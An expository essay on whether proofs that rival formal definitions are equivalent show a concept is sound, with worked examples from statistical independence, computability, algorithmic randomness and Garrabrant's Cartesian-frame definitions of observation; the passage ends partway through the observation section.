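# Proving Rival Formal Definitions Equivalent as a Test of Whether a Concept Is Sound

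## What does it mean to prove two definitions equivalent?

To prove two definitions equivalent is to show that they apply to exactly the same cases. The question arises because researchers who want an exact definition of a notion they already use loosely often end up with several. The best-known success is computability. In the 1930s logicians defined it in very different ways, proved that the definitions picked out the same functions, and took the agreement as a sign that they had captured something real. People working on AI alignment (how to get AI systems to do what their developers and users intend) and on decision theory (the formal study of rational choice) now have competing definitions of observation, knowledge, optimization, agency and deception. Equivalence proofs are an appealing way to test whether these concepts are sound, though they establish less than people sometimes assume.

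### Informal concepts and formalizations

An *informal concept* is the working notion people have before anyone defines it. A *formalization* is a precise mathematical definition of that concept. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who called the two the explicandum and the explicatum, wanted a formalization to be similar to the informal concept, exact, fruitful and simple. Only similarity concerns the match between the two. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication*, Carnap held that a formalization can't be correct or incorrect in the sense of capturing the informal concept exactly, because the informal concept is itself inexact. For example, the International Astronomical Union's 2006 definition of "planet" excluded Pluto and kept the other eight planets. One can think that definition was a poor choice, but it would be strange to call it false.

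This doesn't make formalization a free choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) separates stipulative definitions, which give a word a meaning regardless of how people used it before, from descriptive ones, which are open to objection if they fit existing use poorly. Carnap's kind is in between, because it keeps the central uses and stipulates the rest. Andrei Kolmogorov, whose 1933 axioms are the standard basis of probability theory, devoted only two pages of his book to how the axioms relate to the world. But he agreed in a 1939 letter that a formal axiomatization should come with an analysis of its real meaning. *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2018), which reproduces the letter, argues that we may study any formalism we like, but may call it probability only if we can explain its relation to the phenomena that probability theory was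 originally about.

A proof can't establish that a formal definition matches an informal concept, because proofs need exact statements and the informal concept doesn't have one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), the logician Stephen Kleene gave roughly this reason in 1952 for seeking evidence, rather than proof, that the standard definition of computability was right. Saul Kripke later disagreed and tried to derive from a theorem of logic that the definition was right. But any such derivation needs a premise connecting the informal concept to something formal, and anyone who doubts the definition can also doubt that premise.

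Two formalizations can be compared by proof because both are exact. The *extension* of a definition is the set of cases to which it applies, and the *domain* is the class of objects over which we compare definitions, such as functions on the whole numbers. An *equivalence theorem* is a proof that two formalizations have the same extension within a stated domain. A *one-way implication* is a proof that whatever meets one definition also meets the other, without a proof of the converse. If the two extensions match only under an added assumption, the result is a *conditional equivalence*.

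An equivalence theorem proves that two definitions agree on every object in the domain, including objects nobody has examined, so it is much stronger than a record of agreement on familiar examples. But it does not show that the definitions have the same meaning. On a common philosophical view, for example, nothing could be water without being H2O, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "water" and "H2O" differ in sense.

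### Three definitions of independence that agree

Statistical independence is a small example of all of this. Informally, two things are independent if, roughly, learning how one turned out gives you no information about how the other turned out. Let the domain be pairs of random variables (quantities whose values depend on chance) that each take finitely many values. Here are three formalizations.

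- The product rule: $P(X=x, Y=y) = P(X=x)\,P(Y=y)$ for every pair of values.
- Unchanged conditional probabilities: $P(Y=y \mid X=x) = P(Y=y)$ for every $y$ and for every $x$ that has positive probability.
- Zero mutual information, where the mutual information is

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} P(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)},$$

measured in bits, with the sum running over the pairs of values that have positive probability.

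The first two are easy to prove equivalent. Kolmogorov's theory defines $P(Y=y \mid X=x)$ as the ratio $P(X=x,Y=y)/P(X=x)$, so multiplying or dividing by $P(X=x)$ turns either condition into the other. Where $P(X=x)$ is 0, both sides of the product rule are 0, so it holds automatically.

Proving that the product rule is equivalent to zero mutual information takes slightly more work. If the product rule holds, every fraction inside the logarithm is 1, so every logarithm is 0 and so is the sum. The converse follows from the inequality $\ln t \le t-1$, which is an equality only at $t=1$. Setting $t = P(x)P(y)/P(x,y)$ for each pair of values with positive joint probability, multiplying by $P(x,y)$ and adding up gives minus the mutual information (in natural logarithms) on the left and the sum of $P(x)P(y) - P(x,y)$ over those pairs on the right. The right side can't exceed $1 - 1 = 0$, so mutual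 information is never negative. If it is exactly 0, then $t=1$ for every pair that can occur, so the product rule holds for those pairs. Their products already add up to 1, which leaves 0 for the pairs that can't occur, so the rule holds for them too. The encyclopedia article *Mutual information* expresses the same result using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. Mutual information is the divergence between the actual joint distribution and the one the product rule would give, and a divergence is zero only when the two distributions coincide.

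### Zero correlation, which does not agree

A fourth candidate is zero correlation. The covariance of X and Y is $E[XY] - E[X]E[Y]$, where $E$ denotes the average, and correlation is covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. Independence implies zero covariance because, by the product rule, the average of XY equals the average of X times the average of Y. *uncorrelated vs independent*, a Carnegie Mellon University course note, gives a short proof.

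Two variables can have zero covariance without being independent. Let X be −1, 0 or 1 with probability 1/3 each, and let Y be X squared. Y is completely determined by X, so the two are dependent. The average of X is 0. XY is X cubed, which here equals X, so its average is also 0, and therefore the covariance of X and Y is 0.

| X | Y | Actual probability | Probability under the product rule |
|---|---|---|---|
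| −1 | 0 | 0 | 1/9 |
| −1 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2/9 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/9 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/9 |

The product rule fails in every row. The conditional version also fails, because the probability that Y is 1 is 2/3 overall, but 1 when X is 1 and 0 when X is 0. The mutual information is the average of $\log_2(3/2)$, $\log_2 3$ and $\log_2(3/2)$, about 0.918 bits, which is all of the uncertainty in Y. The University of Regina handout *Covariance Zero Does Not Imply Independence* (2007) uses the same construction with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. With those probabilities, the covariance is again 0 and the mutual information is exactly 1 bit.

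Covariance detects only a straight-line trend. Y falls as X goes from −1 to 0 and rises as X goes from 0 to 1, so the two halves cancel. Counting equations also explains the failure. Once the separate probabilities of X and Y are fixed, a table with three values of X and two of Y still has two free entries. The product rule determines both, but zero covariance is a single equation and leaves one entry free.

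This also shows where to look for a conditional equivalence. If X and Y each take only two values, the table has one free entry, so one equation is enough. For example, if X is 1 when event A happens and 0 when it doesn't, and Y is defined the same way for event B, their covariance is $P(A \cap B) - P(A)P(B)$, which is zero exactly when the product rule holds. Someone who tested the four definitions only on pairs of events would find that they always agree, but would be wrong to conclude that they agree for random variables in general.

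A more famous assumption is joint normality, meaning that the two variables together follow a two-dimensional bell curve. For that case Krafft (2013), in *Correlation and Mutual Information*, derived a formula which in bits reads

$$I(X;Y) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1-\rho^2),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation. Mutual information is then zero exactly when correlation is. The assumption has to be the full one, though. Let X follow a bell curve, toss a fair coin, and let Y be X on heads and −X on tails. Y follows the same bell curve, the correlation is 0, and yet X and Y always have the same size. When each variable is normal separately but the pair might not be, Krafft shows that the formula survives as a lower bound: the mutual information is at least that large. In the coin-toss example the bound is 0, which is true and no help.

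### Agreement on rankings, or only at zero

Every definition so far has given a yes or no answer. Correlation and mutual information also measure how dependent two variables are, and measures can agree to different degrees. Squared correlation and mutual information always rank jointly normal pairs in the same order, because mutual information rises with $\rho^2$ in the formula above, so on these pairs they are *ordinally equivalent*. The term is common in work on how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, where *Bayesian Measures of Evidential Support* applies it to two measures that always agree on which of two arguments has the higher value.

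Philosophers in that field often treat ordinal equivalence as sufficient. Vassend (2017), in *Confirmation and the ordinal equivalence thesis*, argues that a ranking alone can't settle whether evidence *substantially* favors one hypothesis over another, and that it doesn't support conclusions from average values, even when the conclusion is itself only a ranking. Squared correlation and mutual information illustrate the problem with averages, because they rank individual jointly normal pairs the same way but can rank groups of pairs in opposite orders. Suppose one group has two such pairs, both with correlation 0.9, and another has two with correlations 0.5 and 0.99. Average squared correlation is higher in the first group (0.81 versus about 0.62), but average mutual information is higher in the second (about 1.52 bits versus 1.20).

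Two measures can also be zero in exactly the same cases yet disagree about which of two dependent pairs is more dependent. Covariance and mutual information do this for the pairs of events discussed earlier. An event of probability 1/10 paired with itself has a covariance of 0.09 and mutual information of about 0.47 bits. Two fair coins that match three times out of four have a covariance of 0.125 and mutual information of about 0.19 bits. The coins are therefore the more dependent pair by covariance, but the less dependent pair by mutual information.

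### Equivalent definitions share their counterexamples

If two formal definitions have the same extension on some domain, they apply to exactly the same cases there. Any case in that domain that meets one definition but plainly falls outside the informal concept is therefore a counterexample to both. This means that proving the definitions equivalent doesn't rule out an error they share, a concern the logician Georg Kreisel raised about computability in 1965 when he asked, "what excludes the case of a systematic error?"

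Equivalent definitions of independence can all be wrong about the same case. Suppose a machine makes biased coins, with the chance of heads equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Let A be the event that a coin's chance of heads is exactly 0.9, and B the event that the coin lands heads. A single point in a continuous range has probability 0, so $P(A \cap B)$ and $P(A)P(B)$ are both 0, and A and B are independent under the product rule. If each event is treated as a yes-or-no variable, their mutual information is also 0. They are independent under the conditional definition too, because it covers only values with positive probability. Yet anyone who learned A should change their estimate of the chance of heads from 0.5 to 0.9. All three definitions are wrong here, and the proof that they are equivalent guarantees that whenever one is wrong, the others are too. In a simpler example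 from Coletti and Scozzafava, two events that can't both happen are logically dependent, but they satisfy the product rule if one of them has probability 0.

These are *degenerate cases*, meaning extreme or empty ones. A defender of the standard definitions can reasonably reply to the coin machine example that we should ask about the coin's bias as a whole variable instead of about one exact value. The mutual information between bias and heads is about 0.28 bits, which seems right. Another response is to change the underlying theory. Karl Popper's axioms take conditional probability as basic, so $P(B \mid A)$ can be 0.9 even when $P(A)$ is 0. If we then drop the positive-probability clause from the conditional definition, A and B count as dependent under that definition but still count as independent under the product rule. This doesn't refute the equivalence theorem, because the theorem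 relied on Kolmogorov's ratio, and Popper's axioms don't define conditional probability that way.

The pair X and X squared already shows a more ordinary failure. Suppose the informal concept was influence. X determines Y, but Y does not determine X, because X could be −1 or 1 when Y is 1. All three definitions are symmetric, so swapping X and Y changes neither the verdict nor the 0.918 bits. All three are therefore the wrong kind of definition for a concept with a direction, and proving them equivalent to one another would not reveal that.

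*Confluence* is agreement among formalizations with separate motivations. Chen (2026), in *Varieties of confluence arguments, part 1*, borrows the term from the logician Robin Gandy. Chen also points out that someone can conjecture that their definition is equivalent to somebody else's while suspending judgment on whether their own is correct. So equivalence and correctness are different claims, though confluence may sometimes be evidence for correctness.

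We call an informal concept *sound* if a single formal notion captures it without arbitrary choices. This raises two questions about contested concepts such as observation, knowledge and agency. If someone proves that rival formalizations of a concept are equivalent, what does that show about whether the concept is sound? If the formalizations are not equivalent, is the problem in the concept, in one of the definitions, or only in the choice of domain?

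## Why did agreement settle computability but not randomness?

Computability and randomness each have several formalizations that look unrelated but are equivalent. Nearly all logicians regard computability as settled. But people who study random sequences also have a hierarchy of different notions of randomness, and they disagree about whether any of them deserves to be called *the* definition.

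### Three definitions of a computable function

The informal concept behind computability is the *effective method*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as a finite list of exact instructions that a person could follow with pencil and paper, without insight or ingenuity, and that gives the right result after finitely many steps. Long multiplication is an example. A function on the whole numbers is computable in the informal sense if some effective method gives its values.

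Proving that no method exists for a problem requires an exact definition of a method, whereas proving that one exists only requires writing it down. Logicians needed such a definition for David Hilbert's *Entscheidungsproblem* (decision problem), which asked for an effective method of telling whether any given formula of a basic logical system is provable. In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently concluded that there is none, using very different definitions. Here is how to compute 2 + 1 under three definitions from that period.

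- *λ-definability*, due mainly to Church and Stephen Kleene, uses expressions for functions and a process of repeated substitution. The number 2 is the expression $\lambda f.\lambda x.f(f(x))$, meaning "apply $f$ twice", and 1 is "apply $f$ once". The expression for addition takes two numbers $m$ and $n$ and applies $f$ first $n$ times and then $m$ more times. Substituting 2 and 1 into it leaves "apply $f$ three times".
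- *General recursiveness*, which Kurt Gödel presented in 1934 building on an idea of Jacques Herbrand's, defines functions by equations. With $S$ for "the next number after", the equations for addition are $x+0=x$ and $x+S(y)=S(x+y)$. A value counts as computed once someone derives it by substituting numbers and replacing equals with equals.
- *Turing computability* uses a machine with finitely many internal states that reads and writes one square of a tape at a time. To add 2 and 1, it starts with two strokes, a blank and one stroke, fills in the blank, and erases the last stroke.

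Church and Kleene proved that the λ-definable functions of positive integers are exactly the general recursive ones. Turing learned of Church's proposal while preparing *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936). The paper describes his notion as equivalent to Church's, though "very differently defined", and outlines a proof in an appendix.

The proofs work by simulation. A Turing machine can do substitutions, and it can search through all derivations from a set of equations until one gives the value. In the other direction, a machine's complete condition at any moment (its tape, position and internal state) is finite, so a number can represent it. The step from one condition to the next is then a simple function on numbers. Both equations and λ-expressions can express this function and its repetition until the machine halts.

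The *Church-Turing thesis* is the further claim that this class contains every function an effective method can compute. Conversely, an effective method can compute every function in the class, because a Turing machine program is an effective method.

### What changed Gödel's mind

The first evidence for Church's definition was that it kept covering the functions Kleene tested. Subtracting 1 is awkward in the λ-calculus, and Church had almost concluded that it was impossible when Kleene found a way to do it in 1932. After that, according to recollections that Chen quotes, every function Kleene tried to prove λ-definable turned out to be so.

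Gödel called Church's proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory". Church replied that if Gödel offered any definition that seemed even partially satisfactory, he would prove that λ-definability included it. Gödel then offered general recursiveness, which Church and Kleene proved equivalent to λ-definability. Church wrote in 1936 that the equivalence of two such different and equally natural definitions strengthened the case that they were as general as the usual understanding of computability allowed. By 1952 Kleene could list more equivalent definitions, and he called their agreement "a strong indication that this class is fundamental". Chen classifies the ways people use such agreement and treats this case as the prototype.

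The agreement doesn't seem to have persuaded Gödel, even though one of the definitions was his own. At the time he wasn't convinced that general recursiveness covered all possible recursions. If it didn't, the theorem would show only that λ-definability left out the same functions. Emil Post, who published another definition in 1936, thought that identifying effective calculability with recursiveness was a "working hypothesis", and that Church, by presenting it as a definition, had hidden the need to keep checking it.

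Turing's paper offered a different kind of argument. Turing started from a person calculating on squared paper and asked what such a person can do. Rescorla, in *Church's Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability*, follows the logician Wilfried Sieg in finding five constraints:

1. The symbols under observation and the person's state of mind together fix the next step.
2. The person can immediately recognize only a fixed finite number of symbolic configurations.
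3. Only a fixed finite number of states of mind matter.
4. The person can change only symbols that are under observation.
5. The person can shift attention only a bounded distance at each step.

Turing then argued that a Turing machine can compute anything a person can compute within these limits. Rescorla finds "state of mind" ill-defined and Turing's proof hard to follow. The limits also apply only to human calculators, so a device that printed arbitrarily many symbols at once would break them. But the argument goes from facts about people following rules to a formal class, which a proof that two formal classes are equivalent cannot do. According to Kleene, Gödel seems to have accepted Church's thesis only after Turing's formulation appeared. Church agreed that Turing's version had "a more immediate intuitive appeal" than his own.

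Gödel did value the agreement later. In a 1946 address, he attributed the importance of Turing's concept largely to its not depending on the choice of formalism. But the agreement seems to have mattered to him only once there was an independent reason to think one of the definitions was right.

### The theorem depends on how the machines write numbers

Turing machines work on strings of marks and the λ-calculus works on expressions, not directly on numbers. Any comparison of the functions they compute therefore depends on a convention about which string or expression stands for which number. Textbooks differ over small matters, such as whether zero is no strokes or one stroke. These differences don't affect which functions are computable, but stranger conventions do.

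Rescorla gives a recipe. Choose any set of numbers such that infinitely many numbers are in it and infinitely many are not. Let strings with an even number of strokes stand for the members in increasing order, and let strings with an odd number of strokes stand for the rest. If the set is the prime numbers, the notation begins like this:

| Strokes on the tape | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
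| Number they stand for | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 6 |

In this notation, a machine that can only tell even from odd can test for primes. Primes are easy to test for anyway, but the same method works for the code numbers of the statements provable in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. If those axioms are consistent, no recursive function can decide which numbers are among these code numbers, but in the right notation a machine can do so by checking whether the number of strokes is even. Every function that takes only finitely many values is Turing-computable in some notation.

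The obvious reply is that nobody could use such a notation. To ask the machine about a statement, we would first have to translate the statement's ordinary code number into strokes, which is as hard as answering the original question. Rescorla accepts Church's thesis and agrees that we should exclude these notations. But he objects that excluding them for not being computable relies on the concept that Turing's analysis was supposed to explain. Turing's five constraints can't exclude them, because they cover only how symbols are handled, not what the symbols stand for.

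This is a limited problem. Turing's argument still covers functions from strings to strings, as Rescorla grants. The equivalence theorem is also still correct for functions on numbers if everyone fixes an ordinary notation, but it is false if "Turing-computable" means computable in some notation or other.

Proofs by simulation have a similar limit. The expression $\lambda x.x$ returns its input, while $\lambda x.\lambda y.x(y)$ returns a function that applies that input to $y$. A Turing machine with both expressions on its tape can tell them apart by comparing their symbols, but no λ-expression can tell them apart when applied to them. Suppose one returned "true" for the first and "false" for the second. Logicians have proved that "true" and "false" remain unequal if we add to the λ-calculus a rule that $\lambda y.x(y)$ equals $x$. But this rule makes the two expressions equal, so their results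 would have to be equal too, which is a contradiction.

The λ-calculus can simulate the comparison if someone first converts both expressions into numbers, but no λ-expression can do the converting. Two systems that simulate each other can therefore differ in what they can do with their own objects, so mutual simulation is weaker than full equivalence. The theorem of the 1930s is about whole numbers in ordinary notation, and respectable definitions of computability over the real numbers are not all equivalent.

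### Three definitions of a random sequence

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin forever and writes 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Some possible sequences, such as all zeros, seem clearly not random. Probability alone doesn't explain why, because every individual sequence has probability 0. We also can't require a random sequence to avoid every property of probability 0, since each sequence has the property of being exactly that sequence. But we can require it to avoid only the probability-0 properties that algorithms can handle, an idea that goes back to Church. *Key Developments in Algorithmic Randomness* (Franklin and Porter, 2019) describes three approaches that developed from the 1960s on.

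- *Typicality.* A *Martin-Löf test*, after Per Martin-Löf, is a series of sets $U_1, U_2, \dots$ of infinite sequences. The set $U_k$ has probability at most $2^{-k}$, and one program lists, for each $k$, the finite beginnings that put a sequence in $U_k$. A sequence fails the test if it lies in every $U_k$. For example, let $U_k$ be the sequences with 0 in the first $k$ even-numbered positions. The sequences that fail are those with 0 in every even-numbered position. A sequence is *Martin-Löf random* if it fails no test.
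- *Incompressibility.* It takes only a short program to print 50,000 ones, but printing the results of 50,000 coin tosses almost certainly takes a program about as long as the results. Let $K(A_n)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the first $n$ bits of sequence $A$, in a language where no program is the beginning of another. The sequence is incompressible if there is a constant $c$ such that $K(A_n) \ge n - c$ for every $n$.
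- *Unpredictability.* A betting strategy, or *martingale*, gives the capital $d(\sigma)$ that a gambler has after seeing the string $\sigma$. The bets are fair, so $d(\sigma)$ is the average of $d(\sigma 0)$ and $d(\sigma 1)$. A sequence is unpredictable if no strategy makes unlimited money on it, among strategies whose capital a program can approximate from below.

Leonid Levin and Claus-Peter Schnorr independently proved that the incompressible sequences are exactly the Martin-Löf random ones, and Schnorr proved the same for the unpredictable ones.

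The proofs convert between probability, betting odds and code length. A bet on an event of probability $2^{-k}$ can pay $2^k$ to 1, and the event also allows a code that saves about $k$ bits. To go from compression to a test, let $U_k$ contain every sequence with some beginning that a program shortens by at least $k$ bits. Because no program is the beginning of another, the sum of $2^{-K(\sigma)}$ over all strings is at most 1, so $U_k$ has probability at most $2^{-k}$. In the other direction, each string of length $n$ in the list for $U_{2k}$ gets a code of length $n-k$. The codes for $U_{2k}$ use at most $2^k \cdot 2^{-2k} = 2^{-k}$ of the available space, and adding this over all $k \ge 1$ gives at most 1, so all the codes fit. A sequence in every $U_{2k}$ therefore has beginnings that can be shortened by any number of bits.

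A betting strategy gives a test because a gambler who starts with 1 unit has a chance of at most $2^{-k}$ of ever exceeding $2^k$. The sequences on which the gambler does so form the $k$th level of the test. To turn a test with levels $U_k$ into a strategy, let $d_k(\sigma)$ be the probability that a sequence beginning with $\sigma$ lies in $U_k$, and let the gambler's capital after $\sigma$ be the sum of $d_k(\sigma)$ over all $k$. The capital starts at 1 or less. On a sequence that fails the test, each $d_k$ eventually reaches 1, so the capital grows without limit.

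The theorem needed a modified measure of complexity, so there is some justice in the objection that researchers arranged the agreement. Andrei Kolmogorov's original measure, $C$, allows one program to be the beginning of another. Martin-Löf found that no infinite sequence is incompressible under $C$, because every sequence has infinitely many beginnings, of length $n$, that a program shortens by at least $\log_2 n$ bits. The modified measure requires a program to show where it ends. This requirement is natural and isn't tailored to Martin-Löf's tests.

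Another way to repair the original measure is to require only that infinitely many of a sequence's beginnings resist compression by more than a constant. Miller's *Every 2-Random Real Is Kolmogorov Random* and a converse by Nies, Stephan and Terwijn together prove that the sequences meeting this condition are exactly the *2-random* ones, which are random even against tests that can look up whether any given program ever halts. This class is strictly narrower than Martin-Löf's.

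### Schnorr's objections

Schnorr had proved that Martin-Löf randomness matches a betting definition, but he didn't like the strategies it used. A program can approximate the gambler's capital from below but perhaps not from above, so the gambler may never know how close an estimate is to the true value. According to *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* (2009), Schnorr saw no evident reason to allow this, and called Martin-Löf's sequences "hyperzufällig" (hyperrandom). Requiring the capital to be computable gives *computable randomness*. Schnorr proved that some sequences defeat every computable strategy but still fail a Martin-Löf test, so this definition is broader than Martin-Löf's.

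His second objection was that a gambler's winnings might grow too slowly for anyone ever to notice. If a win counts only when the capital keeps overtaking some computable rate of growth, the sequences on which no computable strategy wins are called *Schnorr random*. They form a still broader class.

Each of these notions has its own equivalence theorems. Schnorr randomness has a test version, in which the probability of every level must be computable, not just bounded. It also has an incompressibility version, which uses only programming languages whose halting probability is a computable number. Computable randomness has a test version too, and another from calculus. A number between 0 and 1 has a computably random binary expansion exactly when every computable nondecreasing function has a derivative there.

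The proof sketch above shows why requiring computability produces two notions instead of one. If the levels of a test have computable probabilities, the strategy built from them is computable. But if we start from a computable strategy, the probability that its capital ever exceeds $2^k$ needn't be computable. A program can list the winning beginnings, but it may have no way to determine how many are still to come. Martin-Löf's definitions require only the list, so the translation works in both directions. With the computable definitions, it works only from tests to strategies, and the two definitions are not equivalent.

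### Bets in any order

Letting gamblers choose the order in which they read the bits might have answered Schnorr's first objection while keeping Martin-Löf's class. Ordinary gamblers bet on the bits in order. Here, a gambler with a computable strategy may use the bits seen so far to choose which unread bit to look at next. A sequence is *Kolmogorov-Loveland random* if no such gambler makes unlimited money on it. If these sequences had turned out to be the Martin-Löf random ones, Martin-Löf's definition would have had a betting version with nothing uncomputable in it.

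Merkle, Miller, Nies and colleagues (2006), in *Kolmogorov-Loveland randomness and stochasticity*, listed the equivalence of Kolmogorov-Loveland and Martin-Löf randomness among the major open problems in the field. They also proved that the two notions are close: if a computable rule splits a Kolmogorov-Loveland random sequence into two parts, at least one part is Martin-Löf random. Petrović (2026), in *How far is Kolmogorov-Loveland randomness from Martin-Löf randomness?*, strengthened this result for a large family of computable rules, showing that the part the rule selects is always Martin-Löf random.

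Liu and Meng (2026), in *Separating Kolmogorov–Loveland randomness from Martin-Löf randomness*, then proved that the two notions differ, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra helping to construct the key probability distribution. Their starting point is a hidden pattern in which three fair bits must contain an even number of ones. A test can read all three bits and check the rule. Any two of the bits look like independent coin tosses, so a gambler can profit from the rule only by identifying the three positions while at least one bit is still unread.

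Liu and Meng impose systems of such parity rules on infinitely many separate blocks of positions. A system of $r$ independent rules holds with probability $2^{-r}$, and at most $2^d$ programs of length $d$ could describe one. If $r$ is much larger than $d$, one Martin-Löf test can cover every system with a short enough description, whichever ones are in use. A gambler, however, has to know which ones are in use. Liu and Meng hide each block in a much larger pool of positions, chosen so that any given strategy will probably either read the whole pool or leave a fixed fraction of it unread. If it leaves enough unread, the rules never determine the next bit. If it reads everything, it can bet only a small total on the few positions that matter. Almost every sequence made this way is Kolmogorov-Loveland random, but all of them fail the same Martin-Löf test.

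The table lists the main notions of randomness from strictest to most permissive. Every sequence that is random by one row's definition is also random by the definitions in the rows below it, and none of these implications reverses.

| Notion | Gamblers that the sequence must defeat |
|---|---|
| 2-randomness | Those in the next row, with the added ability to look up whether programs halt |
| Martin-Löf randomness | Those whose capital a program can approximate from below |
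| Kolmogorov-Loveland randomness | Those with computable strategies who can choose the order of the bits |
| Partial computable randomness | Those who bet in order, with computable strategies that may be undefined on some sequences |
| Computable randomness | Those who bet in order, with computable strategies that are always defined |
| Schnorr randomness | The same, but a win counts only if it keeps overtaking some computable rate |

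### Porter's case against the argument from agreement

Some people hold that Martin-Löf's definition captures the true notion of randomness. *Randomness* (2015) calls this the Martin-Löf-Chaitin thesis and compares it to the Church-Turing thesis, since neither is a mathematical proposition that anyone could prove or refute. An obvious argument for the Martin-Löf-Chaitin thesis is that three differently motivated definitions agree.

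Christopher Porter, a mathematician and philosopher, rejects that argument. He holds that the equivalence of several definitions of a random sequence is not evidence that they capture the intuitive conception of randomness. He reads the equivalence theorems as instances of what he calls *schematic equivalence*, and argues that this reading unifies the many definitions and gives researchers a reason to look for such theorems.

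The mathematics partly supports this. "Passes every test", "defeats every gambler" and "resists every compressor" are templates, each with a blank for the resources allowed. Long before Martin-Löf, Jean Ville had proved that a set of sequences has probability 0 exactly when some betting strategy makes unlimited money on every sequence in the set. His theorem doesn't involve algorithms, so much of the agreement comes from a general connection between probability and betting, which holds whatever one thinks about randomness and doesn't determine how to fill in the blank. The templates don't agree automatically, though. Filling the blank with "computable" in the obvious way produced two notions, and researchers had to adjust the wording to get equivalent test, betting and compression definitions of each.

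There is also a selection effect. Franklin and Porter say that researchers typically pay attention to a notion of randomness if it has several equivalent formalizations, interacts well with computability theory or explains some broader phenomenon. If having several equivalent formalizations helps a notion get studied, the well-studied notions would tend to have them.

Martin-Löf's definition has other advantages that are good reasons to work with it. A single test detects every sequence that fails any Martin-Löf test, whereas no single Schnorr test does the same for Schnorr's definition. Such a universal test is convenient for mathematicians, but it was never part of the everyday idea of randomness. Martin-Löf's definition was also the first to guarantee the standard statistical laws, such as the frequency of ones settling at 1/2, but Schnorr random sequences obey that law too.

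Porter (2016), in *On Analogues of the Church–Turing Thesis in Algorithmic Randomness*, goes further and argues that we shouldn't judge definitions of randomness by the intuitive conception at all. Many theorems hold "almost everywhere", meaning with probability 1, and for each we can ask which sequences are typical enough never to be an exception. For the theorem that nondecreasing functions have derivatives almost everywhere, the answer is the computably random sequences, as described above. For its extension to functions that can rise and fall but whose total movement is finite, the answer is the Martin-Löf random sequences. On this view, neither definition has to be wrong, because each describes the sequences that are typical for a different theorem.

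### Whether the informal concept decides the disputed cases

Computability and randomness both have several classes, so the number of classes doesn't show that computability is more stable. Turing's class has narrower and wider neighbors, and they have equivalence theorems too. The functions computable in polynomial time (roughly, those a computer can handle without the work growing unmanageably as inputs get longer) form a narrower class, which can be defined either by machines or by recursion equations. A wider class contains the functions that a machine can eventually get right if it may revise its answer finitely many times and never has to signal that it has finished. These are exactly the functions a machine could compute if it could look up whether programs halt.

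The informal concept of an effective method singles out Turing's class. A method that allows endless revision isn't effective, because someone following it never knows whether the current answer is final. Polynomial time is too narrow, because nobody meant to limit the time. Logicians had used a narrower definition, now called primitive recursion, until Wilhelm Ackermann described a function outside it that anyone with enough patience could compute by following rules. People agreed at once that the definition was too narrow. A function outside Turing's class that a person could plainly compute by rote would refute the Church-Turing thesis in the same way, and in ninety years nobody has found one.

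Mathematicians have found many sequences on which the definitions of randomness differ, but they haven't agreed on whether those sequences are random. Liu and Meng's sequences seem nonrandom because they obey infinitely many exact rules, yet they also seem random because no gambler with a computable strategy can make unlimited money from those rules. Schnorr's standard of what a gambler can actually use is much like the one that excludes endless revision from effective methods. But effectiveness was part of the concept of computability, and it isn't clear that it is part of the concept of randomness. Tossing coins doesn't help, because with probability 1 a fair coin produces a sequence that is random by every definition in the table, so the disputed sequences essentially never come up.

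## Do eight definitions of observation agree?

Turing analyzed computation by asking what a person following rules can do. The AI alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant similarly analyzed observation by asking what an agent can make its choices depend on. His *Eight Definitions of Observability* (2020) gives eight formal definitions of this idea and offers proofs that they are equivalent. Readers found gaps in the proofs and a counterexample, but the equivalence holds after small repairs. The result covers only exact observation of finitely many alternatives.

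### Agents and environments as tables

Most models of an agent assume that the agent has inputs and outputs. Garrabrant wanted to derive them from something simpler, partly because real agents are parts of the world they act on and have no sharp boundary. Garrabrant starts with a table called a *Cartesian frame*. Each row is an option open to the agent, each column is a way the environment could be, and each entry is the resulting world. Here is the frame for someone who can check the weather before deciding whether to carry an umbrella. U and N stand for umbrella and no umbrella, and R and S for rain and sun.

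| Option | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Always carry | UR | US |
| Never carry | NR | NS |
| Carry only in rain | UR | NS |
| Carry only in sun | NR | US |

Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, define a frame over a set of worlds $W$ as a triple $(A, E, \cdot)$. $A$ is the set of options (rows), $E$ is the set of environments (columns), and $a \cdot e$ is the world that results from option $a$ in environment $e$. They treat two frames $C$ and $D$ as the same if, after we delete duplicate rows and columns, the frames differ only in how their options and environments are labeled. This relation is called *biextensional equivalence* and written $C \simeq D$. For example, suppose the agent could carry the umbrella in either hand, but the worlds don't record which. The table would then have duplicate rows, and the frame would be equivalent to the original.

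### Following a plan

Let $V = \{S_1, \dots, S_n\}$ be a finite partition of $W$, meaning that every world is in exactly one of the parts $S_1, \dots, S_n$. In the example, the parts are the rainy worlds (UR and NR) and the sunny worlds (US and NS).

Under the *subset* definition, an agent observes a part $S$ if, for any two of its options, it also has an option that acts like one of them in $S$ and like the other elsewhere. Formally, for all $a_0, a_1 \in A$ there is an $a \in A$ such that, for every $e \in E$,

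$$a \cdot e = \begin{cases} a_0 \cdot e & \text{if } a \cdot e \in S \\ a_1 \cdot e & \text{if } a \cdot e \notin S. \end{cases}$$

The agent observes the partition if it observes every part. In the umbrella frame, the third row matches "always carry" in rain and "never carry" otherwise, and the other pairs of options have suitable rows too. An agent who can't check the weather has only the first two rows, so it has no row for this combination and doesn't observe the weather.

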